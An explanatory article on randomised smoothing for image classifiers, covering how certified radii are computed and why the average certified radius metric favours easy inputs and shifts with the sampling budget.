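# Average certified radius and robustness on hard inputs in randomised smoothing

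## What does randomised smoothing certify, and how is it scored?

Randomised smoothing builds image classifiers whose predictions are provably stable under small changes to the image. It runs an ordinary neural network on many copies of an image with random noise added to the pixels, and returns the most common label. The frequency of that label determines a distance, the certified radius, and no change to the image smaller than that distance can alter the prediction. Each test image has its own radius, so researchers need a summary of the radii to compare classifiers. Since 2020 many have used the mean, called the average certified radius (ACR). In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) reviewed conference papers from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that trained or redesigned a network and claimed the best results so far. Eight of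 the ten reported ACR, and seven based that claim on ACR alone.

### Adversarial perturbations and certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker chooses to make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers can usually find one for a correctly classified image, and it is often too faint for a person to see. Work on smoothing measures the size of the change by its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of L2 size 1.0 could shift one pixel across its whole range, 100 pixels by a tenth of the range, or 1,000 pixels by about 3%. These examples come from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the paper behind the version of smoothing that most of the field uses.

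A defence that withstands one attack may still fail against a stronger one, as many that had looked sound later did. Attacks give an upper bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy, while certificates give a lower bound (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022, *Robust and Accurate*). Certificates are harder to get. As of 2019, methods that determine exactly whether a harmful perturbation exists had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem. It needs only the network's predictions, so it works with a network of any size or design.

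### The guarantee

Call the ordinary network the base classifier. Choose a noise level σ, and add to every pixel value an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns whichever label the base classifier is most likely to give under that noise. Let p_A, the noisy accuracy, be the probability that the base classifier gives an image its correct label under the noise. If p_A is above 0.5, the smoothed classifier is right about the image, and Cohen and colleagues proved that it returns the same label for every perturbation of L2 size below

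R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. At p_A = 0.5 the radius is zero. Some other values:

| p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | R at σ = 0.25 | R at σ = 0.5 | R at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 0.77 | 1.55 | 3.09 |

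More noise multiplies the radius, but it also makes the images harder to recognise and so lowers p_A.

The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image. A share p_A of the cloud lies in the region of image space where the base classifier gives the correct label. An attacker who perturbs the image moves the whole cloud, and the prediction stays correct as long as the region still holds more than half of it. Nobody can map this region for a real network, so the proof assumes the worst possible shape. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, shows that this shape is everything on one side of a flat boundary, with the attacker pushing the image straight at the boundary. No other shape with the same p_A loses more of the cloud for a push of the same length. The image starts at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the boundary. After a push of length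 d, the share of the cloud on the correct side is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which drops to one half when d reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a shorter proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They showed that Φ⁻¹(p_A) can fall by at most 1/σ for each unit of distance the image moves. If p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) starts at 2.33, so the image has to move at least 2.33σ before this value reaches zero and the correct label loses its majority.

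The bound is tight if p_A is all that is known about the base classifier. No larger radius is provable, because for any bigger perturbation there is some base classifier with the same p_A whose smoothed prediction changes. A given smoothed classifier may still be robust well beyond its certified radius. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which the smoothed classifier returns the same label everywhere, yet the formula gives a radius arbitrarily close to zero. The certified radius is therefore a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's robustness, and it doesn't apply to the base network, which is as easy to fool as before when queried once on the clean image.

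### Gaussian training and the two datasets

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the network labels noisy images correctly. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so at σ = 0.5 the noise typically has an L2 norm of about 28, while the certified radii are mostly below 2. The noisy copies look very different from clean images, so a network trained only on clean images may not label them correctly.

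Cohen and colleagues therefore trained on noisy images, as earlier work on smoothing had done. For each training image, Gaussian training draws m noisy copies, computes the usual cross-entropy loss (a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability) on each, and updates the network using the average loss. Gaussian training is the baseline for every later method, including SmoothAdv from Salman and colleagues, which adds adversarial attacks to the training.

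Nearly all the results are for two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, with 10,000 of them for testing. ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The base classifiers are usually residual networks, with 110 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet.

### The CERTIFY procedure

No one can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' procedure, CERTIFY, works as follows for one image.

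1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, normally 100, and take the most frequent label as the candidate prediction.
2. Run it on N fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate label appears. N is the certification budget, which Cohen and colleagues set at 100,000.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound on the label's true probability. The bound is too high with probability at most α, the failure probability, which they set at 0.001.
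4. If the bound is above 0.5, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain, which scores as a radius of zero.

The second step uses fresh copies because, if a label came first in the first batch by luck, its count in that batch would make it look too strong.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard tool for proportions. Given k appearances in N trials, it is the probability p at which k or more appearances would occur only a fraction α of the time. If the label appears 80,000 times in 100,000 trials, the bound is about 0.796. At σ = 0.5 this gives a radius of 0.41, compared with 0.42 for an exact p_A of 0.8. To avoid an abstention, the label needs roughly 50,500 appearances in 100,000, slightly more than a bare majority. Even if the label appears in every trial, the bound is below 1, so N also limits how large the radius can be. *Treatment of Statistical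 Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound is more conservative than necessary and provides an optimal replacement that uses extra randomness.

CERTIFY also simplifies the theorem's formula for the radius. The full formula is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the runner-up label. CERTIFY assumes that the runner-up has all the probability outside the top label, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues observed that the remaining probability does tend to fall on a single label, so the assumption usually reduces the certified radius only slightly.

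Certification is slow. On one 2019-era graphics card, certifying a single image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Published ImageNet figures often rest on a sample of 500 images. Some recent work uses fewer noise samples per image: *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) both certify CIFAR-10 with N = 10,000, while keeping α at 0.001.

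### Two meanings of p_A

CERTIFY certifies the most frequent label without checking whether it is correct. As a result, the literature uses p_A in two ways. Cohen and colleagues and Park and colleagues define it as the probability of the most likely class. In *MACER*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) instead write the radius using the probability of the correct label. Sun and colleagues use both meanings. Their abstract describes p_A as the accuracy of the base model on noisy data, while their background section defines it as the maximum over classes.

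If the base classifier labels a picture of a cat "dog" on 97% of its noisy copies, then under the first meaning, the probability of the most likely label, p_A is 0.97 and the smoothed classifier has a radius of 1.88σ around a wrong answer. Under the second, the probability of the correct label, p_A is at most 0.03 and the radius is zero. With ten classes, the most likely label always has a probability of at least 0.1, so the first meaning cannot produce values near zero. Sun and colleagues plot many CIFAR-10 images near zero, which makes sense only if they are measuring the probability of the correct label. From here on, p_A has that meaning. Whenever it exceeds 0.5, the correct label is also the most likely one, and the two definitions agree.

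CERTIFY abstains when no label has a majority, even if the smoothed classifier is right, as when the correct label has probability 0.4 and two others have 0.3 each. Certified accuracy at radius zero is therefore slightly lower than the smoothed classifier's accuracy. On 500 ImageNet images, with a Gaussian-trained network at σ = 0.25, Horváth and colleagues measured 66.8% for certified accuracy at radius zero and 68.8% for the smoothed classifier's accuracy.

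### Certified accuracy and its average

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The published figures are approximate because each certificate has a probability of up to α of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction, which lowers the figure by about 0.2 percentage points for 10,000 images and 99.9% confidence, but they left it out as negligible.

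Certified accuracy falls as the radius r increases, and the curves of two classifiers often cross. Zhai and colleagues compared their training method, MACER, with SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. MACER had higher certified accuracy at radii of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, but lower at 0.75 (43% against 47%). They argued that two such models are hard to rank unless one is better at every radius, so they also reported the mean certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. The mean was 0.556 for MACER and 0.538 for SmoothAdv.

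This mean is still in use. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of networks with an unconventional design, reports it alongside certified accuracy at three radii, the largest about 0.03. For the strongest CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy falls only from 80.3% to 79.8% over those radii. The mean radius of 1.18 is therefore the only one of these figures that reflects the network's robustness to larger perturbations.

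ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. An image with certified radius R_i counts towards certified accuracy at every r from 0 to R_i and at none beyond, so it adds a strip of length R_i to the area. Averaged over n images,

ACR = (1/n) Σ R_i = ∫ (certified accuracy at r) dr, with r running from 0 upwards.

Four images with radii 0, 0, 0.4 and 1.2 have a mean radius of 0.4. Their certified accuracy is 50% up to a radius of 0.4 and 25% from there to 1.2, so the area under the certified accuracy curve is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4, the same as the mean. Published figures are also consistent with this equality. For a Gaussian-trained CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues list certified accuracies of 75%, 60%, 43% and 26% at radii of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Joining those points with straight lines gives an area of 0.384. The rest of the curve, out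 to the largest certifiable radius of about 0.95, accounts for the remaining 0.03 of the reported ACR of 0.416.

### One distribution behind every score

With σ fixed, the radius depends on p_A and nothing else. An image reaches radius r exactly when σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ≥ r, which is the same as p_A ≥ Φ(r/σ). Certified accuracy at r is therefore the share of images whose p_A is at least Φ(r/σ), give or take the sampling error that CERTIFY allows for. The results of Cohen and colleagues for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 can be reread in this way:

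| Radius r | p_A needed | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 0.691 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.841 | 43% |
| 0.75 | 0.933 | 32% |
| 1.0 | 0.977 | 22% |
| 1.25 | 0.994 | 14% |
| 1.5 | 0.9987 | 8% |

Equal steps in radius correspond to smaller and smaller steps in p_A. The first step covers a range of 0.19, and the last covers less than 0.005. About a third of the images have a p_A below 0.5, and 22% have one above 0.977.

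ACR is the mean of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) over the test set, counting zero for every image whose p_A is at or below 0.5. The distribution of p_A over the test set therefore determines both the ACR and the certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues show how to recover the part of this distribution above 0.5 from a published accuracy curve, and they use it to predict scores under a different sampling budget without running the network again. With σ = 1.0, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a p_A of 0.69 in principle. With only 100 noisy copies and α = 0.01, the requirement rises to 0.81, and 31.6% of CIFAR-10 test images meet it for the network that Sun and colleagues trained.

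An easy input has a p_A close to 1, and a hard input has a p_A below 0.5 or only just above it. Some studies use a single threshold instead. Sun and colleagues, for example, count everything above 0.5 as easy and everything below as hard when they compare how strongly the two groups influence training. Under either definition, whether an image is easy or hard depends on the network and the noise level. In the CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues, the share of images without a correct certified prediction grows from 23% at σ = 0.25 to 34% at 0.5 and 53% at 1.0. Each of these images adds zero to the ACR, whether its p_A is 0.49 or 0.01.

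## Why does average certified radius favour easy inputs?

Raising an image's p_A adds nothing to the ACR if p_A stays below 0.5, but even a tiny rise adds a lot of radius when p_A is already close to 1. This imbalance follows from the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so it holds for every network and dataset. Whether it makes ACR a bad score is less clear, because that depends on how hard each improvement is to achieve and which perturbations the user cares about.

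### How steeply the radius rises

Let z = Φ⁻¹(p_A), so that R = σz and p_A = Φ(z). As z increases, p_A grows at a rate equal to the height of the bell curve at z, which is exp(−z²/2)/√(2π). The slope of the radius is σ divided by that height:

dR/dp_A = σ√(2π) · exp(z²/2).

The bell curve is very low far from its centre, so a small gain in probability there corresponds to a large increase in z, and therefore in the radius.

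| p_A | z | Slope dR/dp_A | Compared with the slope at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5σ | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 5.7σ | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 37.5σ | 15 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 297σ | 118 |
| 0.99993 | 3.81 | about 3,600σ | about 1,400 |

The last row is the ceiling for N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound that CERTIFY returns when every noisy copy gets the correct label. The slope is zero below 0.5 and 2.5σ just above it. Sun and colleagues describe the slope near 0.5 as close to zero, but just above 0.5 it is small only in comparison with the slope near 1.

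That zero radius comes from CERTIFY's simplification of the theorem. With label probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, CERTIFY abstains, but the full two-label formula gives a radius of 0.14σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this formula can certify such images and helps most at high noise levels, where the probability spreads over more labels.

Raising an easy image's p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases its radius from 2.33σ to 3.09σ, a gain of 0.76σ. A hard image that starts at p_A = 0 has to reach about 0.78 to gain as much. (Sun and colleagues put this probability at 0.76, using rounded radii that allow for sampling error.) The easy image needs 9 more correct labels per thousand noisy copies, and the hard one needs 778. Raising p_A from 0.99 to the ceiling adds 1.49σ, more than raising it from 0 to 0.9.

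Zhai and colleagues had already run into this steepness in 2020, when they tried to train a network by maximising its certified radius directly. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ is so large near 1 that the training gradients explode. They therefore limited how much radius could count towards the training objective.

### Why spreading p_A apart can raise the average

Above 0.5, the slope keeps increasing with p_A, because the second derivative, 2πσz · exp(z²), is positive whenever z is. The radius is therefore a convex function of p_A there, and including the flat stretch below 0.5 keeps it convex over the whole range. For any convex function, the average of the values at two points is at least as large as the value at their midpoint. So if the mean p_A over the test set stays fixed, the ACR is lowest when every image has the same p_A, and spreading the p_A values out can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

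The ACR can rise even when the mean p_A falls. If two images both have p_A = 0.9, the smoothed classifier gets both right and their average radius is 1.28σ. If one p_A then rises to 0.9999 and the other drops to 0.4, the radii become 3.72σ and zero, which average 1.86σ. The ACR has gone up by 45%, although the classifier now gets only one image right and the mean p_A has fallen from 0.9 to 0.7. With sampling error at N = 100,000, the ACR still rises, from about 1.3σ to about 1.7σ.

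Misclassifying an image lowers ACR least when its p_A is just above 0.5. Misclassifying one with p_A = 0.6 takes 0.25σ off the sum of the radii, and raising another image's p_A from 0.99 to 0.995 makes up for it. At p_A = 0.55 the loss is only 0.13σ. Sun and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that assigns every image the same label, whose ACR has no upper bound as N grows.

A high ACR is therefore weak evidence that a classifier gets most images right. A classifier with a p_A of 0.9999 on 60% of its images and zero on the rest has an ACR of 2.23σ, which is higher than the 2.05σ of a classifier with a p_A of 0.98 on every image. This example counts against the reasoning of Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. They expect a smoothed classifier that performs well to have most of its p_A values near 1 and almost none below 0.5,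 because otherwise its ACR would be small.

### Are easy inputs cheaper to improve?

The slope measures how much radius a given rise in p_A adds, but not how hard that rise is to achieve. Sun and colleagues concede that raising p_A may be no easier for easy images. They hypothesise that concentrating on easy images increases the ACR, and test this by training networks.

Raising p_A may be harder for easy images. In the flat-boundary picture behind the theorem, the certified radius is the distance from the image to the boundary. Suppose training moves the boundary 0.5σ further from two images, one at p_A = 0.6 and one at 0.999. The first rises to 0.77 and the second to 0.9998. The first rise is more than 200 times as large, yet both images gain 0.5σ of radius. The radius increases steeply with p_A near 1, but this only compensates for how little p_A can still rise.

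*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses a more realistic model. A network gives each label a score, and the margin, which is the top label's score minus another label's, varies from one noisy copy to the next. Averaging the scores of several networks leaves the mean margin unchanged but reduces its spread, so the margin has the same sign on more copies. The same reduction in variance raises the top label's probability less for images further from the decision boundary.

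With only two labels and a Gaussian margin of mean c and standard deviation s, p_A equals Φ(c/s), and the certified radius is σc/s. A 10% cut in s then has these effects:

| p_A before | p_A after | Gain in radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.389 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.611 | 0.03σ |
| 0.9 | 0.923 | 0.14σ |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.26σ |
| 0.999 | 0.9997 | 0.34σ |

In this model, the same intervention adds more radius to easy images, but the advantage is much smaller than the slopes alone would suggest. The image at 0.999 gains about 12 times as much radius as the one at 0.6, rather than about 115 times as much.

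The top row matters more, because the image at 0.4 has a negative mean margin, so a narrower spread makes the network wrong more often. Its p_A falls, but this doesn't lower the ACR. Horváth and colleagues observe that averaging networks generally makes the label probabilities "more polarized". Their ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an ACR 5% to 21% higher than that of their strongest member.

The scale therefore determines how much of the bias towards easy images remains. Above zero, the radius is linear in z, so moving two correctly classified images apart by equal amounts in z leaves the average unchanged if both stay correctly classified. On any scale, though, the radius is zero when p_A is at or below 0.5. An image with p_A = 0.1 is 1.28σ on the wrong side of the boundary, and raising its p_A to 0.5 adds nothing to the ACR.

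### The case for averaging the radius

The usual alternative is certified accuracy at one chosen radius, but the choice of radius can change how models rank. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) compared four robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks under attacks that could change each pixel value only up to a set limit. An adversarially trained network had the fewest errors of the four at a limit of 1/255 (38%) and the most at 8/255 (92%). Of the 22 conference papers they reviewed, 12 gave results for a single limit.

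An average over all radii removes that freedom. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) used this argument for a similar score in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*. Their score is the area between a network's accuracy under attack and the accuracy of guessing. ACR is the corresponding area for certified accuracy, with zero as the baseline.

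Researchers who report ACR have also defended it as a way to handle the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) reports it alongside certified accuracies for this reason. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) argues that a higher σ doesn't automatically raise the ACR, because misclassified images count as zero. That is true, but a misclassified image loses only the radius it would otherwise have had, which is close to zero for the images most at risk of being misclassified.

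It may also be reasonable for easy images to have much larger radii than hard ones. Some images are close to images of another class, and a large radius around them would include images that should have a different label. *SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) found that strong perturbations of CIFAR-10 images could change their visible content, and argued that robustness should be set separately for each image.

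The best defence of ACR is that it suits a user who is as worried about perturbations of size 1.5 as about those of size 0.1. ACR is the area under the certified accuracy curve, so a percentage point of accuracy counts the same at every radius. For such a user, an image with p_A = 0.55 is nearly as bad as a misclassified one, because its guarantee ends at 0.13σ, and it should add almost nothing to the score. Large perturbations can also be realistic threats. Woods and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network that had 68.4% accuracy on clean images with one that had 90.9%. The less accurate network did better once the attack exceeded an L2 size of about 0.72, and they judged images changed by that amount to be generally indistinguishable from the originals.

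### What equal weighting assumes

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) defines robustness as expected performance over a probability distribution of perturbation sizes. If nothing is known about the application, it suggests a uniform distribution from zero to a size that no classifier under comparison can handle. ACR fits this definition because, when divided by the largest certifiable radius, it equals the expected certified accuracy for a perturbation size drawn uniformly between zero and that radius.

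The choice of distribution can decide the ranking. At σ = 0.5, the equal pair of images from before has radii of 0.64 and 0.64, and the unequal pair has 1.86 and 0. If all radii count, the unequal pair has the higher average, 0.93 against 0.64. If only perturbations up to 0.5 matter, each radius is capped at 0.5, and the equal pair has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.25. The order switches at a cut-off of 1.28.

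The same thing happens with real networks. These are CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 from Zhai and colleagues, for their own method and for SmoothAdv:

| Network | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACER | 66% | 53% | 38% | 19% | 12% | 0.726 |
| SmoothAdv | 50% | 44% | 38% | 29% | 23% | 0.709 |

MACER's certified accuracy is 16 points higher than the SmoothAdv network's at radius zero and 11 points lower at radius 1.75. These differences nearly cancel, so the two ACRs are within 3% of each other, although most users would prefer one network to the other. Zhai and colleagues had picked this SmoothAdv network from hundreds of published ones because it had the largest ACR at its noise level. Another SmoothAdv network, which Sun and colleagues tested at the same noise level, has an ACR of only 0.684 but a certified accuracy of 65.3% at radius zero.

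Many applications also need a minimum accuracy. McCoppin and colleagues give the example of a mail-sorting system that costs more than it saves once its error rate exceeds 5%. Their score therefore counts only perturbation sizes at which accuracy is at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the score would count MACER's accuracy up to a radius of about 0.6, and SmoothAdv would score almost zero.

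Using ACR to measure robustness therefore involves two value judgements. One is that the first 0.1 of an image's radius, without which the prediction isn't certified at all, is worth no more than the last 0.1. The other is that a gain on one image can offset a loss on another, whoever bears the loss. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns to recognise certain people.

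Valuing all gains in p_A above 0.5 equally would not be neutral either. It would weight each radius r by exp(−r²/(2σ²)), because the area under that curve from zero to the certified radius is proportional to p_A − 0.5. The weights would depend on the noise level σ. Accuracy at radius 1.0 would count 61% as much as accuracy at radius zero for a network with σ = 1.0, but only 0.03% as much for one with σ = 0.25, even if both faced the same attacker.

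## Why do rankings depend on the number of noise samples?

A network's ACR depends on N, the number of noise samples used to certify each image. More samples bring CERTIFY's lower bound on p_A closer to the true value, which increases the radius most for easy images. Changing N can therefore reverse the ranking of two classifiers.

### The largest certifiable radius

Suppose the base classifier labels all N noisy copies of an image correctly. If the true probability of a correct label is p, this happens with probability p^N. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p at which that probability equals α, which is α^(1/N). The radius is then σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), and no image can get a larger one. With α = 0.001, the ceiling is:

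| N | Highest bound on p_A | Largest radius | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

For large N, the bound is about 1 − 6.9/N, where 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1/α. With N = 100, an error rate of almost 7% remains possible even if all the copies get the correct label. The ceiling on the certified radius grows without limit as N increases, but very slowly. Doubling it from 3.8σ to 7.6σ would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ copies per image.

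Measured accuracy curves stop at this ceiling. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) certified one CIFAR-10 network, trained with MACER at σ = 0.5, using several numbers of noise samples, N. With N = 91,400, 13.4% of the test images had a certified radius of at least 1.75. With N = 22,000, none did, because the ceiling was 1.71. Certified accuracy at radius zero hardly changed, from 62.2% to 61.8%.

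The sharp drop at the end of the curve comes partly from the Clopper–Pearson bound. The bound never exceeds α^(1/N), so it is never wrong for an image whose p_A is above that value, and the allowed failure probability goes unused. The randomised bound in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* uses this probability by drawing a number w uniformly between 0 and 1. When the model classifies every noisy copy correctly, the bound becomes (α/w)^(1/N). At N = 100,000 and w = 0.5, this raises the largest radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. If w is at or below α, the bound reaches 1 and the radius is infinite, which happens for about one in a thousand of the images with a perfect count. A single infinite radius makes the ACR infinite, so anyone who averages these radii has to cap them first.

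### A constant classifier can reach any ACR

ACR can grow without limit as the number of noise samples N increases, because the largest certifiable radius does too. Sun and colleagues prove that, for any target M and failure probability α, a classifier that always predicts the same class has an ACR above M if N is large enough.

Take a test set with K classes and let the classifier always predict the most common one. At least a share 1/K of the images belong to that class. All their noisy copies get the correct label, so each has a radius of σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). The other images add zero. The ACR is therefore at least

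(σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

This exceeds M when α^(1/N) > Φ(MK/σ). Taking logarithms gives (log α)/N > log Φ(MK/σ). Both logarithms are negative, so solving for N reverses the inequality:

N > log α / log Φ(MK/σ).

Any whole number above this ratio will do. (The published proof prints the ratio upside down.)

The required N is impractically large for a dataset with many classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, the constant classifier has an ACR of 0.19 at σ = 0.5 and N = 100,000. It would need about 5 × 10²⁹ noisy copies per image to match the ACR of 0.562 achieved by the Gaussian-trained network that Sun and colleagues tested.

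The theorem also has little bearing on classifiers that aren't constant. Gaussian noise can reach every point of image space, so p_A equals 1 only if the base classifier gives the same label almost everywhere, as Cohen and colleagues point out. For any other network, every p_A is below 1, and the ACR approaches a finite limit as N grows.

### Two classifiers that change places

Sun and colleagues also give an example with only two classes, equally common, and σ = 1. One classifier always predicts the same class, so it is right about half the images and its ACR is half the ceiling. The other has a p_A of 0.9 on every image and gets them all right. With α = 0.001 their scores are:

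| N | Constant classifier | p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | **0.565** | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | **0.756** |
| 200 | **0.913** | 0.909 |

The order reverses between 50 and 100 copies and again between 100 and 200. At small N, the bound for the second classifier is far below 0.9, and the radius it loses is large compared with the largest radius that can be certified, which is also low. As N grows, the second classifier's ACR levels off at 1.28, while the constant classifier's keeps rising. At N = 100,000, the constant classifier leads by 1.91 to 1.27.

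The last column of the table assumes that exactly 90% of the noisy copies get the correct label, for example 45 out of 50. This simplification matters because the margins are small. Real counts vary from image to image, and an unusually high count adds more radius than an equally low one removes, so averaging over this variation raises the last column to about 0.560, 0.77 and 0.915. The second classifier then still leads narrowly at N = 200. Both reversals still occur, but the constant classifier overtakes the second classifier at a slightly larger N than in the table.

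### Real models at one fixed N

Sun and colleagues conclude from this example that ACR is unsuitable for comparing algorithms when the budget varies. But most published comparisons on CIFAR-10 use N = 100,000 and α = 0.001 for every network, so no method gains from a larger budget. The example is also extreme, since the constant classifier has a p_A of exactly 1 on half the images and 0 on the rest.

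For real networks, the choice of N matters mainly when scores are close. At σ = 0.5 and N = 100,000, Sun and colleagues report an ACR of 0.760 for their method, which concentrates on easy images, and 0.757 for CAT-RS, a training method from 2023. CAT-RS has higher certified accuracy at radii up to 0.75, and their method has higher accuracy from 1.0 upwards. A smaller N shrinks the largest radii most, so converting the published accuracy curves to N = 1,000 puts CAT-RS ahead by roughly 0.004. Gaussian training is well behind both methods at both values of N.

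At σ = 0.25, Sun and colleagues' method has a higher expected ACR than CAT-RS at every N, so their ranking cannot reverse in this way. Their method has more images above every level of p_A from 0.5 upwards, and the radius increases with p_A at any N.

Comparing scores across papers is riskier, because some recent work uses N = 10,000. An image whose noise samples are all classified correctly then gets a radius of 3.20σ, 16% less than with N = 100,000. That gap is larger than most differences between modern training methods.

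### What fewer copies cost

Chen and colleagues took 962 minutes on one graphics card to certify 500 ImageNet images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. Running time is roughly proportional to the number of copies, so the obvious way to save time is to use fewer.

Seferis and colleagues derived a formula for the loss. They approximate the Clopper–Pearson bound with a Gaussian one and assume that nearly all p_A values are above 0.7. The ACR with N copies, as a share of the ACR with unlimited copies, is then about

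1 − 1.64 · z/√N,

where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. This gives 46% at N = 100, 83% at 1,000, 95% at 10,000 and 98% at 100,000. For certified accuracy, averaged over thresholds on p_A between 0.5 and 1, they estimate a loss of at most about z/√N, or 10 percentage points at N = 1,000.

They tested the formula on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers text prompts about images. They added noise to the image, kept a harmful prompt fixed, and had a second language model label each reply as harmful or harmless. With 100 noisy copies of the image, the average radius was about 60% of its value with 1,000 copies and 50% of its value with 10,000, close to the predicted 55% and 49%. Certified accuracy fell much less, by around 10% and 15%. Certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000.

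The formula underestimates how much ACR falls with a smaller N for the image classifiers that Chen and colleagues measured. Cutting N from 91,400 to 14,800 lowered the ACR of their CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5 from 0.667 to 0.621, a loss of 7%, where the formula predicts less than 3%. On ImageNet at the same noise level, cutting N from 144,400 to 22,200 lowered ACR by almost 10%, where the formula predicts 2%. The likely reason is the ceiling that N puts on the certified radius, since many images in these datasets have a p_A so close to 1 that nearly every copy is correct, and the Gaussian approximation fails there. It also fails when p_A is just above 0.5, where a small N can remove the whole certificate. For example, an image with 60 correct copies out of 100 gets no certified radius.

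### Giving easy images more copies

Chen and colleagues proposed input-specific sampling, which chooses a separate N for each image. The user sets a maximum budget, such as 100,000 noisy copies, and the largest loss of radius they will accept, such as 0.05. The procedure then has three steps.

1. Run the base classifier on a pilot batch of 1% of the maximum budget, and compute a range that probably contains p_A.
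2. Look up, in a table prepared in advance, the smallest N that keeps the expected loss within the limit at both ends of that range.
3. Draw the remaining copies and compute the radius as usual.

The table assigns no further noisy copies to an image whose certified radius is zero, and the most to images with p_A near 1. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two images, at p_A = 0.51 and 0.99. Instead of 50,000 copies each, the first gets 35,000 and the second 65,000. The first image's radius falls by 0.002 and the second's rises by 0.003, so the average radius increases with no extra computation.

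The same shift appears on real data. These results are for one ImageNet network at σ = 1.0, certified in 250 minutes either way:

| Sampling | ACR | Radius 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same N for every image (26,000) | 0.917 | 41.0% | 32.6% | 24.0% | 16.6% | 0% |
| Input-specific N (average 25,987) | 0.958 | 40.6% | 31.8% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 13.4% |

The ACR rises by 4.5% although the network is unchanged and certified accuracy falls slightly at small radii. Sun and colleagues report a smaller gap, 2.6%, between CAT-RS and SmoothMix on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. A paper that certified only its own network this way could therefore report progress that came entirely from the sampling.

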